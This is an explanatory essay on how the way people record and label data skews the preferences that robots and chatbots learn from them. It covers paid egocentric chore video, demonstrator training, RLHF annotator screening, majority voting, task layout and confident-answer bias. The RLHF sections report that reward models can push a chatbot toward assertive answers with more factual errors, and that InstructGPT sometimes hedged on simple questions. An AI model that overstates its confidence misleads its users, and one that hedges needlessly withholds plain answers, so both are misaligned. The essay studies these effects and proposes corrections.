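The same formula applies in the park, where b is the initial belief that grass is forbidden. At b = 0.3, a literal learner that sees someone take the pavement raises its belief only to 0.46, so it still thinks grass is probably allowed. Seeing a second walk on the pavement would raise the belief to 0.63. The block-building robot never gets a second hint, because its next move finishes the shape.

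Lazarski and Fisac conclude that a pedagogic robot responds more to people's cues, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good argument for using a pedagogic robot beside someone who knows it is looking for signals and can try another. But a robot that responds more to deliberate cues also responds more to accidental ones, such as a stroll on the pavement. The demonstrator in a stored recording may have left years ago and can't correct a misreading. The literal assumption is usually safer for recordings, unless the instructions given to demonstrators establish that they were teaching.

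### Training the demonstrators

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on helping people to teach and building robots that are easier to teach. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, tried the first approach with 20 novices. Half practised with an augmented-reality headset that displayed a corridor for the robot hand's path, a target grasp and a speed bar. The others practised for the same amount of time without these guides. Everyone then recorded 30 successful demonstrations per task without the guides, and a robot learned to copy each person's actions.

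On two block-lifting tasks, robots that learned from the trained group succeeded 63 percentage points more often on average. Two months later, without further training, the group still had a 39-point advantage when demonstrating how to grasp unfamiliar fruit. These large gains came from practice alone, with no change to the robot and no extra demonstrations.

The trained novices taught very differently from the people on the coloured tiles. A robot that copies actions learns best when the paths, grasps and timing are consistent. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, varying any of these reduced the robot's success by 70 points on average, even though every demonstration completed the task. But an IRL system can benefit from detours that rule out other explanations, so a good teacher has to know what kind of system will use the recording.

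Experts chose the corridor, the grasp and the reference speed, so a trained novice's recordings are also poor evidence of how that person prefers to handle a block. In a later task, the researchers even fixed how often participants reached around an obstacle on each side.

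## Household chores filmed for pay

Sun and colleagues could train their novices in person. Companies that buy videos of housework from thousands of strangers instead publish instructions and refuse to pay for clips that don't follow them. Like in-person training, this teaches people how to move.

The filmers wear a phone or small camera strapped to their heads while they cook, clean or fold clothes. The camera records roughly what they see, so the industry calls the footage egocentric, or first-person, video. It is much cheaper than teleoperation because recording it doesn't require a robot.

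### Who films and who buys

*Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) cites an investment firm's estimate that robotics labs will need between 100 million and 1 billion hours of such video over the next two to three years. The tenfold range suggests that nobody really knows how much they will need, but suppliers are growing fast. Yang's CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, describes Micro1, a Californian company that receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) profiles Memories.ai, a start-up that says it recorded over a million hours in a single month. The company also says three of the top five AI labs are customers, but won't name them.

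Some companies collect video for their own robots. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has an app called Index that pays people to film everyday tasks. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that users had uploaded 37.5 million clips by October 2026. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video from up to 600,000 people within two years. These are the companies' own figures, and some uploaded clips are unusable for training robots.

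Pay varies widely. Yang reports $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, while PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who gets $80 for two hours of footage. Objectways, a data company with offices in southern India, pays home filmers $2.50 per usable hour, according to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026). Its founder told Yang that only about half the footage people submit is usable. If that holds for the home filmers, they earn about $1.25 for each hour they film.

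He also said that some customers pay more for footage filmed in American homes because they expect Americans to buy humanoid robots first. Expectations about who will buy the robots therefore already affect whose homes the robots learn from.

### What makes a clip acceptable

In *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, Wired reporter Reece Rogers describes trying three platforms and earning $21.55 in a week. One of them, Luel, offered $6.60 per hour of video and required hands to be visible 95% of the time. It rejected his five-minute clip of washing up because his hands were out of view too often. A few days later, Luel told him his hands had been visible in 83% of the sampled frames and paid him 55 cents after all.

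Another platform, Kled, asked for one continuous shot of taking out the rubbish, including putting in a new liner. The app stopped recording at about two minutes, before Rogers got to the liner. Anyone inferring his habits from the clip would think he leaves the bin without one. The third, Waffle Video, asked for clips of pouring liquid into clear glass or plastic so that the level was visible, which rules out pouring coffee into a mug.

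Some apps alert workers immediately when their hands leave the frame. A woman in Chennai who films for Objectways told AFP that her app "blares 'hands not detected'", according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Micro1 asks workers to keep their hands visible and move at a natural speed, but MIT Technology Review reported in April 2026 that one Micro1 worker moves slowly with hands raised to keep them in frame.

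The people who assemble datasets often filter again. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people doing their own work. The filtering software keeps only the parts of a recording in which the person's hands are performing the named task. It drops recordings in which the hands are mostly out of frame, requires a minimum share of frames with both hands, and cuts every long stretch without hands. To protect privacy, it also removes any frame it flags as showing a child, along with five seconds on either side.

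Hand visibility has also become a selling point. The page for Build AI's *Egocentric-10K*, a dataset of 10,000 hours of factory video, promotes it as better than earlier datasets at showing hands. Voxel51's *Egocentric-10K Evaluation* describes a benchmark that compares it with two older datasets. Such comparisons give suppliers a reason to make hands more visible, even if that makes people move unnaturally.

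### How the rules could change the footage

Here is how a 95% rule could alter a recording of someone washing up. Every step is an inference:

1. The person reaches into a high cupboard or turns to answer a child, and their hands leave the frame. The app complains, or the platform rejects the clip.
2. Next time they hold their hands higher, move more slowly and put everything they need in front of them before they start.
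3. When the phone rings, they stop filming and start a new clip later.
4. They learn which chores usually pass and film more of those.
5. The platform's filter removes most of the reaching and interruptions that remain.

The rule can distort the data twice, because it affects both what people film and what the platform keeps. Suppose someone likes washing up and sweeping equally, and a platform pays $6.60 per accepted hour. Washing up passes 90% of the time and sweeping 40%, so an hour of filming earns an average of $5.94 for washing up and $2.64 for sweeping. If each dollar is worth 0.3 points to this person and λ = 1, the extra $3.30 acts as a motive g of 0.99, and they film washing up about 2.7 times as often. The platform then rejects more of the sweeping, which adds ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, to the apparent preference for washing up. The accepted footage has about six hours of washing up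 for each hour of sweeping, and a learner infers a preference of 1.80 that the person doesn't have.

These pass rates are illustrative. A platform could replace them with real ones by counting how many clips of each chore it rejects.

Amirian and colleagues' figures suggest that the 95% requirement is hard to meet in ordinary work. Even after filtering, at least one hand was visible in 94.7% of frames on average, and both were visible in 76.3%. In one recording, a watchmaker assembles a movement at a bench, a job that hardly requires looking away, yet both hands are in view only 90.3% of the time. Luel's listing, as Rogers reports it, is unclear about whether one visible hand is enough. If both must be visible, most people would have to change how they work to comply.

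Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *EgoWild2Dex*, recorded people doing unscripted tasks in homes, shops and factories, and found that their heads turned by an average of 15.93 degrees per second. That is 3.8 times the figure for EgoDex, a dataset of tabletop tasks, which works out at about 4.2 degrees per second. The difference could arise because people in staged recordings keep their eyes on their hands, or because people sitting at a table have everything in front of them and little reason to turn. The comparison can't separate the effect of staging from the effect of the task.

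The evidence for slower or more awkward movement is anecdotal. Besides the Micro1 worker, one example is Rogers, who hunched over a cucumber so that the camera would capture all ten fingers. Few people in the camera studies that Herath and colleagues reviewed said they had changed their behaviour, but withholding pay when hands are hidden is a much more direct incentive to do so. A company could test this cheaply by paying some filmers a flat rate with no visibility rule and comparing their movements with everyone else's. The phones in Amirian and colleagues' project already measured acceleration about 100 times a second.

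The demand for variety may make the problem worse. Half of Amirian and colleagues' contributors recorded less than about 21 minutes each, so they had little time to get used to the camera. But according to Shao, buyers also want wrist footage, because a head camera can miss the moment a hand touches an object. A wrist camera would follow the hand into the cupboard, so contributors would have much less reason to hold their hands up.

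### Homes, studios and factories

People who film at home usually choose what to film, but payment affects the choice. Rogers poured Diet Coke back and forth between glasses until it was flat, and said in KAZU's *He filmed himself doing household tasks* (2026), an NPR interview, that he had tied his shoes about 20 times. The frequency of an action in such footage is therefore a poor measure of how often people do it. He also hurried to the bins and back because he was embarrassed to be seen with a phone on his head, and a robot could learn that haste as the normal way to take out the rubbish.

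The choice of task can lead a learner to infer the opposite of a person's real preference. A Micro1 vice-president told Yang that the company encourages people to record anything they would like a robot to do for them. Someone who hates cleaning the oven may therefore film it often, and a learner that treats frequency as a sign of enjoyment will infer that they like it.

In a studio, the client makes most of the choices. Dawn describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate who films herself folding towels in a fake bedroom about 90 times a day, at four minutes a clip, for a total of about six hours. Customers want variety, so she folds them on nearly every part of the bed, and a learner would infer that she doesn't mind where she folds a towel. Instawork, the staffing company in Kava's article, runs shifts in kitchens where workers follow a task list, say each command aloud and repeat one task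 all day. This gives developers good coverage of a movement, but the pace probably reflects practice and boredom more than how anyone would do the task at home, with a meal to get ready in time or guests who need the towels.

Filming people at their ordinary jobs should give more natural footage. The garment worker in 易's article wears a camera while sewing as usual and gets 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages. Instawork also pays vendors in a Bengaluru market by the hour to go about their work. A flat hourly rate gives these workers less reason to pose. But Instawork tells the vendors that the footage will train robots, and a tailor who learns that a robot may take over her job has some reason to teach it badly. The tailor Kava interviewed was uneasy about that possibility, though there is no sign that she taught badly.

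The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) suggests that people can have reasons to act unnaturally on camera even when they don't know what the recording is for. It is based on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories near Delhi, who had to wear head cameras for two weeks without being told that the footage might train AI. At one factory, personnel staff said that clients would see the quality of the stitching and place more orders, leading to pay rises. That would be a good reason to sew with unusual care. Workers would also have good reason to look busy, because the company supplying the cameras, Egolab.AI, offered factory owners reports on when workers were idle or socialising.

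Keeping the purpose of the cameras secret didn't stop workers from changing their behavior because of them. Some guessed the purpose, opened the cameras and watched the clips on their phones. Others repeatedly took the cameras off to spoil the footage, and many who removed them to go to the toilet never put them back on. A manager said nobody wore the camera for a full shift. The recordings would therefore miss many of the breaks and overrepresent the most obedient workers. Egolab's sales material says workers volunteer and can withdraw at any time. These workers dispute that, and the company didn't respond to a request for comment.

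### Acted and unscripted video

For Charades, a 2016 computer-vision dataset, online workers wrote short scripts about everyday activities and other people acted them out at home. Scripts are a practical way to collect activities that people rarely film. But how often an activity appears depends on what the scriptwriters wrote, and an actor may drink from a cup because the script requires it rather than because they are thirsty.

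Other researchers asked people to wear a camera and get on with their lives. Amirian and colleagues compare several first-person collections:

| Dataset | Hours of first-person video | People | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | Unscripted activity in their own kitchens |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | Daily life in nine countries |
| Assembly101 | 167 | 53 | Toy assembly at a laboratory desk |
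| EgoDex | 829 | Not reported | 194 kinds of tabletop task |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | A named task during their own work |

Unscripted collections have gaps too. *ZEGO* (2026) notes that Ego4D and its successor, Ego-Exo4D, documented limits from who took part and how long the batteries lasted. Unscripted video is also expensive to annotate in detail, and *HD-EPIC* (2025), a collection of unscripted home cooking annotated this way, covers only 41 hours in nine kitchens.

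Acting mattered less when the purpose was to recognise activities, because a program can learn what opening a fridge looks like from someone who opens one only for the camera. Waffle's shoelace videos and Objectways' towel videos are much closer to the acted clips in Charades than to the everyday footage in Ego4D. A robot that copies the movements in them also copies how the person did them, so it may learn the acting along with the task.

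### Motion skills and values

One defence of the industry is that robots need this footage to learn how hands move, and that nobody is using it to find out what people value. That describes most current research, in which systems learn to predict movements or what a camera will see next, and developers then train them further on a particular robot.

Several papers report that robots perform better after training on more human video. *ZEGO* reports that the Dyna-2 project increased its human video from 1,000 hours to a million while keeping the later robot training the same. Average performance on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53%, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found that success on four tasks rose at every step from no human video to 7,831 hours, with the robot data and the number of training steps held constant. *EgoScale* (2026) also reports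 consistent gains for robot hands. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a finding that human video can be more useful for early training than the same number of hours from robots.

Later training also gives developers a chance to correct bad habits. Lin and colleagues trained a robot first on 538.9 hours of everyday footage, then on a mix of task-specific human and robot recordings 1.6% as long (under nine hours), and finally on robot data 0.1% as long (about half an hour). The robot succeeded in 96.7% of trials on three long tasks. The hunched posture of some of the people filming may hardly matter if the first stage teaches the robot to hold a cup and the later stages teach it what to do with the cup.

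The small final set of demonstrations has a large influence on how the robot behaves, and it is also the most staged. *Ego4WAM* (2026) found that human demonstrations matched to the robot's task help it handle unfamiliar objects and scenes. *In-N-On* (2025) combines over 1,000 hours of everyday recordings with just over 20 hours of task-aligned ones. This is sensible engineering, but it lets whoever writes the instructions for the task-aligned recordings decide what counts as doing the chore properly.

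Skills and values are hard to separate when the way someone moves reflects what they care about. Waffle paid Rogers by the hour of video, and in his videos he scrubbed dishes until they sparkled. A robot that copies a whole clip learns both the skill of scrubbing and a preference about when a plate is clean enough.

Fragile objects are a harder case. Kava mentions picking up a tomato without crushing it. This takes skill, but people also handle things gently because they would mind breaking them. 易 points out that video reveals little about force or touch, so a robot that learns from video has to judge care largely from visible cues such as speed, and the visibility rules may change those cues.

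Suppose someone normally takes four seconds to put away a wine glass and two seconds for a plastic cup. If they move at half speed for the camera, the glass still takes twice as long as the cup. But if they spend at least four seconds on every item so that the app won't flag them, the recording shows the same care for both. A robot trained on it might then handle the cup as slowly as the glass, which wastes time, or move both faster to save time and break the glass. A developer could recover some of the lost information by asking filmers which of these items they would mind breaking.

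## Annotators who write and rank chatbot answers

Chatbot developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer instead of inferring their preferences from their behavior. But developers decide whom to ask, which questions to use and what people should look for, and these choices all affect the preferences they record.

### Demonstrations and rankings

Annotators produce two kinds of training data, demonstrations and rankings. For a demonstration, an annotator reads a prompt, such as a request for a story about a frog, and writes a good answer. The developer trains the chatbot to copy it, as in behaviour cloning. For rankings, annotators rank answers that the chatbot has written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

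*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes both stages for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, 89% of which they had also written. They ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, 80% of which came from customers. For each of these prompts, one annotator ranked between four and nine answers, so up to 36 pairwise comparisons reflect a single person's judgement.

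The reward model trains on pairs by minimising the average of

−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

where r is the score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If a share p of the labels favour answer A over answer B, this average is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p, which gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This is the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, applied to a group as if it were one person. The reward model therefore comes out the same whether 60% of the group always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or each person picks A 60% of the time.

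### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first had to:

- flag sensitive text, which the researchers had already labelled themselves;
- rank answers by quality, again for comparison with the researchers' labels;
- write answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

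The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. They wanted people who would notice harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. However, most of the screening measured how closely a candidate's judgement matched the researchers' own.

OpenAI also selected the prompts. It removed near-duplicates, accepted at most 200 prompts per customer, and told annotators to skip prompts when the task was very unclear. For most of the project, it admitted customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees.

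Screening of this kind can create agreement. Suppose half the test questions have an answer that everyone accepts. On the other half, the same 60% of candidates always side with the researchers and the other 40% never do. Two random candidates agree on 76% of the questions on average. The dissenters match the researchers on half the questions, so a 75% cutoff rejects all of them, and the remaining annotators agree on everything. Their perfect agreement is not evidence of what the original candidates thought.

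Screening probably wasn't the main source of agreement among InstructGPT's annotators. Those OpenAI had screened agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, whom it hadn't screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The annotators may have agreed because they shared instructions, or because many of the pairs contained one plainly better answer.

An agreement rate of about 73% is also compatible with very different amounts of disagreement about values. Ignoring ties, annotators would agree at about that rate if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. They would also do so if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%, which could include nearly all the questions about politics or religion.

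Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the preferences carried over to other annotators. They split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group. The small difference is good evidence that the models hadn't just memorised individual tastes, but only for people like these annotators. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and they don't claim that these preferences represent human values in general.

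### What laboratories disclose now

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons, or none, for how annotators were chosen and instructed.

*Command A* (2025) describes how people compared Cohere's model of that name with competing models. Annotators saw two answers in shuffled order, scored each from 1 to 5, and then chose between them on a five-point scale. About 65 people contributed to each run of 800 samples. These details help readers judge the evaluation, but they describe a comparison of finished models, not the preference data used to train them.

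Some annotators are now language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving them essentially the same guidelines as human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. The labels also reflect whatever preferences these models acquired in training.

Selecting annotators by agreement remains common. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes keeping only annotators who agree closely with experts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling interview excerpts, tested new recruits on four excerpts on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. This is a sensible check on whether someone understands the task, but if the excerpts were contested, it would exclude people who understand the task and disagree.

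### From a 60–40 split to unanimity

Developers often combine several annotators' labels into one. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), reward models learn to predict the majority label, and developers drop items with a lot of disagreement or give them less weight.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A on every item and 40% prefer answer B. If the developer polls everyone and keeps the majority label, every label in the training set favours A. The reward model can then always reduce its loss by widening the gap between its scores for A and B, so only other features of the training limit how far the gap grows. Smaller panels produce the same effect more weakly.

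| Labels used for training | Share favouring A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator per item | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of 11 | 75% | 1.12 |
| Majority of 101 | 98% | 3.9 |
| Only items on which 3 annotators agree | 77% | 1.22 |
| Only items on which 5 annotators agree | 88% | 2.03 |

Keeping only the items on which all n annotators agree multiplies the inferred gap by n, because the odds for A become (0.6/0.4)ⁿ. With three annotators, this filter also throws away 72% of the items.

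The inflated gap matters when the reward model weighs it against something else. Suppose A is a confident answer, B is a cautious one, and the reward model subtracts 1 point for a factual error. A chatbot trained on single labels would choose a correct cautious answer over a confident one with an error, because confidence adds only 0.41 points. If the labels came from majorities of 11, confidence would add more than 1 point, and the chatbot would choose the confident answer despite its error.

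The chatbot may not reflect the minority's labels even if they are kept. A chatbot that only maximises its score answers A every time, even if A scores just 0.41 higher than B. If the original model gave A and B equally often and RLHF's penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor to save money, so there was no majority vote. Minority choices therefore stayed in the data, but nobody could tell which comparisons contractors would have disagreed on.

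Majority labels are a good idea when the question has a right answer. If each annotator has a 60% chance of naming the correct capital of a country, and they err independently, a majority of 101 will be right 98% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for A and B. Whether the vote removes mistakes or people's values depends on why the 40% disagreed, and you can't tell why from the labels alone.

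Asking the same people again can show how reliable their choices are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their choices were least reliable when they had rated one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer was rated "much better". This makes the test less noisy but leaves out mild preferences.

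In two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. Consistent annotators may still apply different standards. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each will repeat their own ratings when asked again.

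### The effect of the screen

Annotators' judgements also depend on the task's layout. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 people to one of five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Everyone received the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
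| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The log odds of the lowest and highest rates of hate speech differ by 0.32. That is about as large as the average effect of being observed in the 15 studies Berkhout and colleagues pooled, although nobody's audience changed here.

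Annotators applied both labels least often on the single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Classifiers trained on labels from that screen were also slightly worse at identifying offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the other layouts. Classifiers did no better when their test labels came from the same layout as their training labels, so they hadn't simply learned the quirks of one layout.

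### Confident answers and hidden errors

The style of an answer can affect judgements even more than the layout of the task. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several language models to answer cautiously or assertively, without telling the annotators. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the rates after excluding refusals:

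| Requested style | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' labels ranked the styles in the reverse order of their accuracy. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that assertive answers are the most accurate, but the researchers found errors in them twice as often as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

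The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't perfectly neutral. The labels may also miss some errors that a single crowdworker caught. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers combined four people's marks by taking the most common answer. If they did the same here, an error that only one of the four noticed would have been left out.

In the first part of the study, a separate group rated overall quality, and factual errors lowered their scores much less than refusals to answer. In the experiment on style, assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways.

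InstructGPT erred in the opposite direction, sometimes hedging on simple questions. Its annotators were told to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction was partly responsible. A preference for confident or cautious chatbots can therefore come from the instructions as well as from the annotators.

### Performing, making mistakes and getting tired

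Crowdworkers who trust a confident falsehood are making a mistake, and there is no sign that they are trying to impress anyone. If an annotator chose the politer answer because a researcher would see the choice, that would be a performance effect. Mistakes and performance effects affect the data differently and call for different remedies.

Suppose an annotator would privately pick a blunt answer over a polite one 60% of the time. If the annotator is tired and answers a quarter of the questions at random, the share of blunt picks falls to 57.5%. Random mistakes like these weaken the inferred preference for bluntness but can't reverse it. If the annotator isn't tired but knows that someone is checking, and this lowers the log-odds of picking the blunt answer by 0.5, the share falls to 48%, and the annotator appears to prefer politeness. Asking the same questions again would expose many of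 the random answers, but an annotator who picks politeness to please the checker both times will look consistent.

Most recent experiments concern effort and error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any they rejected. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitudes to AI best predicted their performance, with sceptics catching more errors, so the results depend on who does the task even when it has right answers. The extra work gave people a motive to accept figures, but this motive had nothing to do with an audience.

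*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review, notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement between annotators and make poor data look good. Long sessions without breaks cause fatigue and more varied answers. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, people identified less hate speech, and less offensive language, when that task came after a full batch of tweets than when it came first. Fatigue is one possible explanation.

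Annotators may speed up because of practice rather than fatigue. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people who compared 15 pairs of social media posts took 31.7 seconds over the first pair and 13.2 seconds over the last. The researchers attribute this to practice, though the times alone can't rule out declining care.

Annotators may also have no firm preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of these swaps and often praised the answer they had turned down. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out too late, or they may have noticed and not wanted to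 contradict the website, which would be a kind of performance.

Real annotation software doesn't swap people's answers, so the 91% doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong. There is better evidence of unreliable labels in how rarely Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a public dataset: 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu also reversed some labels at random before training reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook the damage. Reversing about 16% halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and the same drop took about 33% in a larger one.

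Monitoring can make annotators more careful, but it can also encourage them to give the answers they think are wanted. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes motivating annotators with questions whose answers are already known. This works for a question about a date, but if the "known" answer concerns whether a joke is offensive, annotators have a reason to guess the developer's opinion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that annotators differ in their preferences, so there may be no correct label to check against.

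None of these experiments varied who would see an annotator's choices, so they don't measure how strong the performance motive is. A developer could tell one randomly chosen group that a researcher will read every choice and another that only totals will be reported, keeping pay, time and layout the same. If the groups differed on questions of politeness or politics but not on arithmetic, that would be fairly good evidence that annotators were performing. Evidence about working conditions is also thin. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites well-documented psychological strain in content moderation and related work, but finds little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers.

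### Asking a broader group

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants chose their own topics, though in some conversations the researchers asked them to raise something controversial or important to their values. They rated answers from up to four of 21 language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines about what makes an answer good.

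The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

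Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. But in the American sample, groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models with higher average ratings across the whole population than representative groups of 100 did. The white groups' choices still tended to leave non-white participants worse off.

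No model was most people's first choice. The most popular model in the American sample had at most a 45% chance of ranking first when a participant compared it with three others chosen at random. Forty carefully screened annotators could agree completely and still produce a chatbot when most users would prefer a different one.

Even with broader recruitment, PRISM's participants all spoke English, worked through an online platform, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. GPT models ranked lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, but the two also differ in topics and incentives, so recruitment may not be the main reason. The values participants stated in a survey corresponded only weakly to the reasons they gave for their choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to study models adapted to individual users, because few other datasets link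 people's choices to detailed profiles.

### Guidelines as a stated standard

Developers can reply that they hire annotators to apply the company's standards, not to survey people's tastes. A company wants its chatbot to be accurate and safe, so it writes guidelines that define what this means. On this view, an annotator who ignores the guidelines is doing the job badly, and agreement with the researchers is a reasonable test of annotators.

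Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which call for different ways of choosing them and handling their disagreements. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers may screen for agreement and overrule anyone who gets a case wrong. If annotators are supplying evidence about what a community finds offensive, the designers need a representative group and should keep its disagreements. If annotators have authority to decide how the chatbot should behave, they should also be a representative group, and the designers have reason to accept decisions they dislike. For this last role, Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point for settling disagreements, but thinks the choice of voting rule needs its own moral argument.

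InstructGPT mixed these roles. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, which fits the first role. But they also told annotators to use their best judgement and, in borderline cases, to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This left room for the annotators' personal taste, much as Tesla's phrase about a five-star Uber driver did.

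The annotators' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who took both sets of labels as evidence of the annotators' own values would conclude that they had changed their minds about honesty.

Writing a standard down doesn't ensure that people apply it. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still missed most errors in assertive answers. Kern and colleagues' annotators could consult the definition of hate speech at any time, yet the layout changed how often they identified hate speech. Some standards also leave difficult judgments to annotators. Outside high-stakes subjects, InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines let a much more helpful answer beat a more truthful one if it was "only slightly less truthful",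 so annotators still had to decide how much truthfulness to give up for extra helpfulness.

A developer could test whether guidelines replace annotators' private taste by recruiting groups from two countries and giving the guidelines to half of each group. If they do, any differences between the countries among annotators without the guidelines should mostly disappear among those who have them. I expect guidelines to replace private taste fairly well on length or format, but much less well on offensiveness.

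Even guidelines that pass would show only that people can apply the company's standard, not that the standard is right. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce annotators' biases, acknowledges that someone must decide which features of an answer count as bias and which as quality. If all annotators favour long answers to the same degree, their choices look the same whether length is a distraction or something people value. The paper recommends that the people affected help decide what counts as bias.

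## Methods for correcting selection and performance

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as bias, removing it requires information that the recordings don't contain. A learner that ignores the recording process recovers R + g + λ·log s, where g is the motive that recording adds and s is the chance that a clip survives. Recovering R alone requires knowing both g and s. Statisticians have well-known methods for dealing with s, but measuring g usually requires changing how people record.

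### Reweighting the kept clips

The simplest correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each kept clip 1/s(τ) times. Suppose the dishwashing family records 200 careful washes and 200 quick ones. The curator again keeps 90% of the careful clips and 30% of the quick ones, leaving 180 and 60. With the right weights, these count as

180 / 0.9 = 200 careful washes

60 / 0.3 = 200 quick washes

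and the learner correctly infers that the family has no preference. Without the weights, it would put careful washing 1.10 ahead.

The weights are only as good as the retention rates behind them. With a guessed rate ŝ in place of the true s, the learner recovers

R(τ) + λ·log( s(τ) / ŝ(τ) ) + constant

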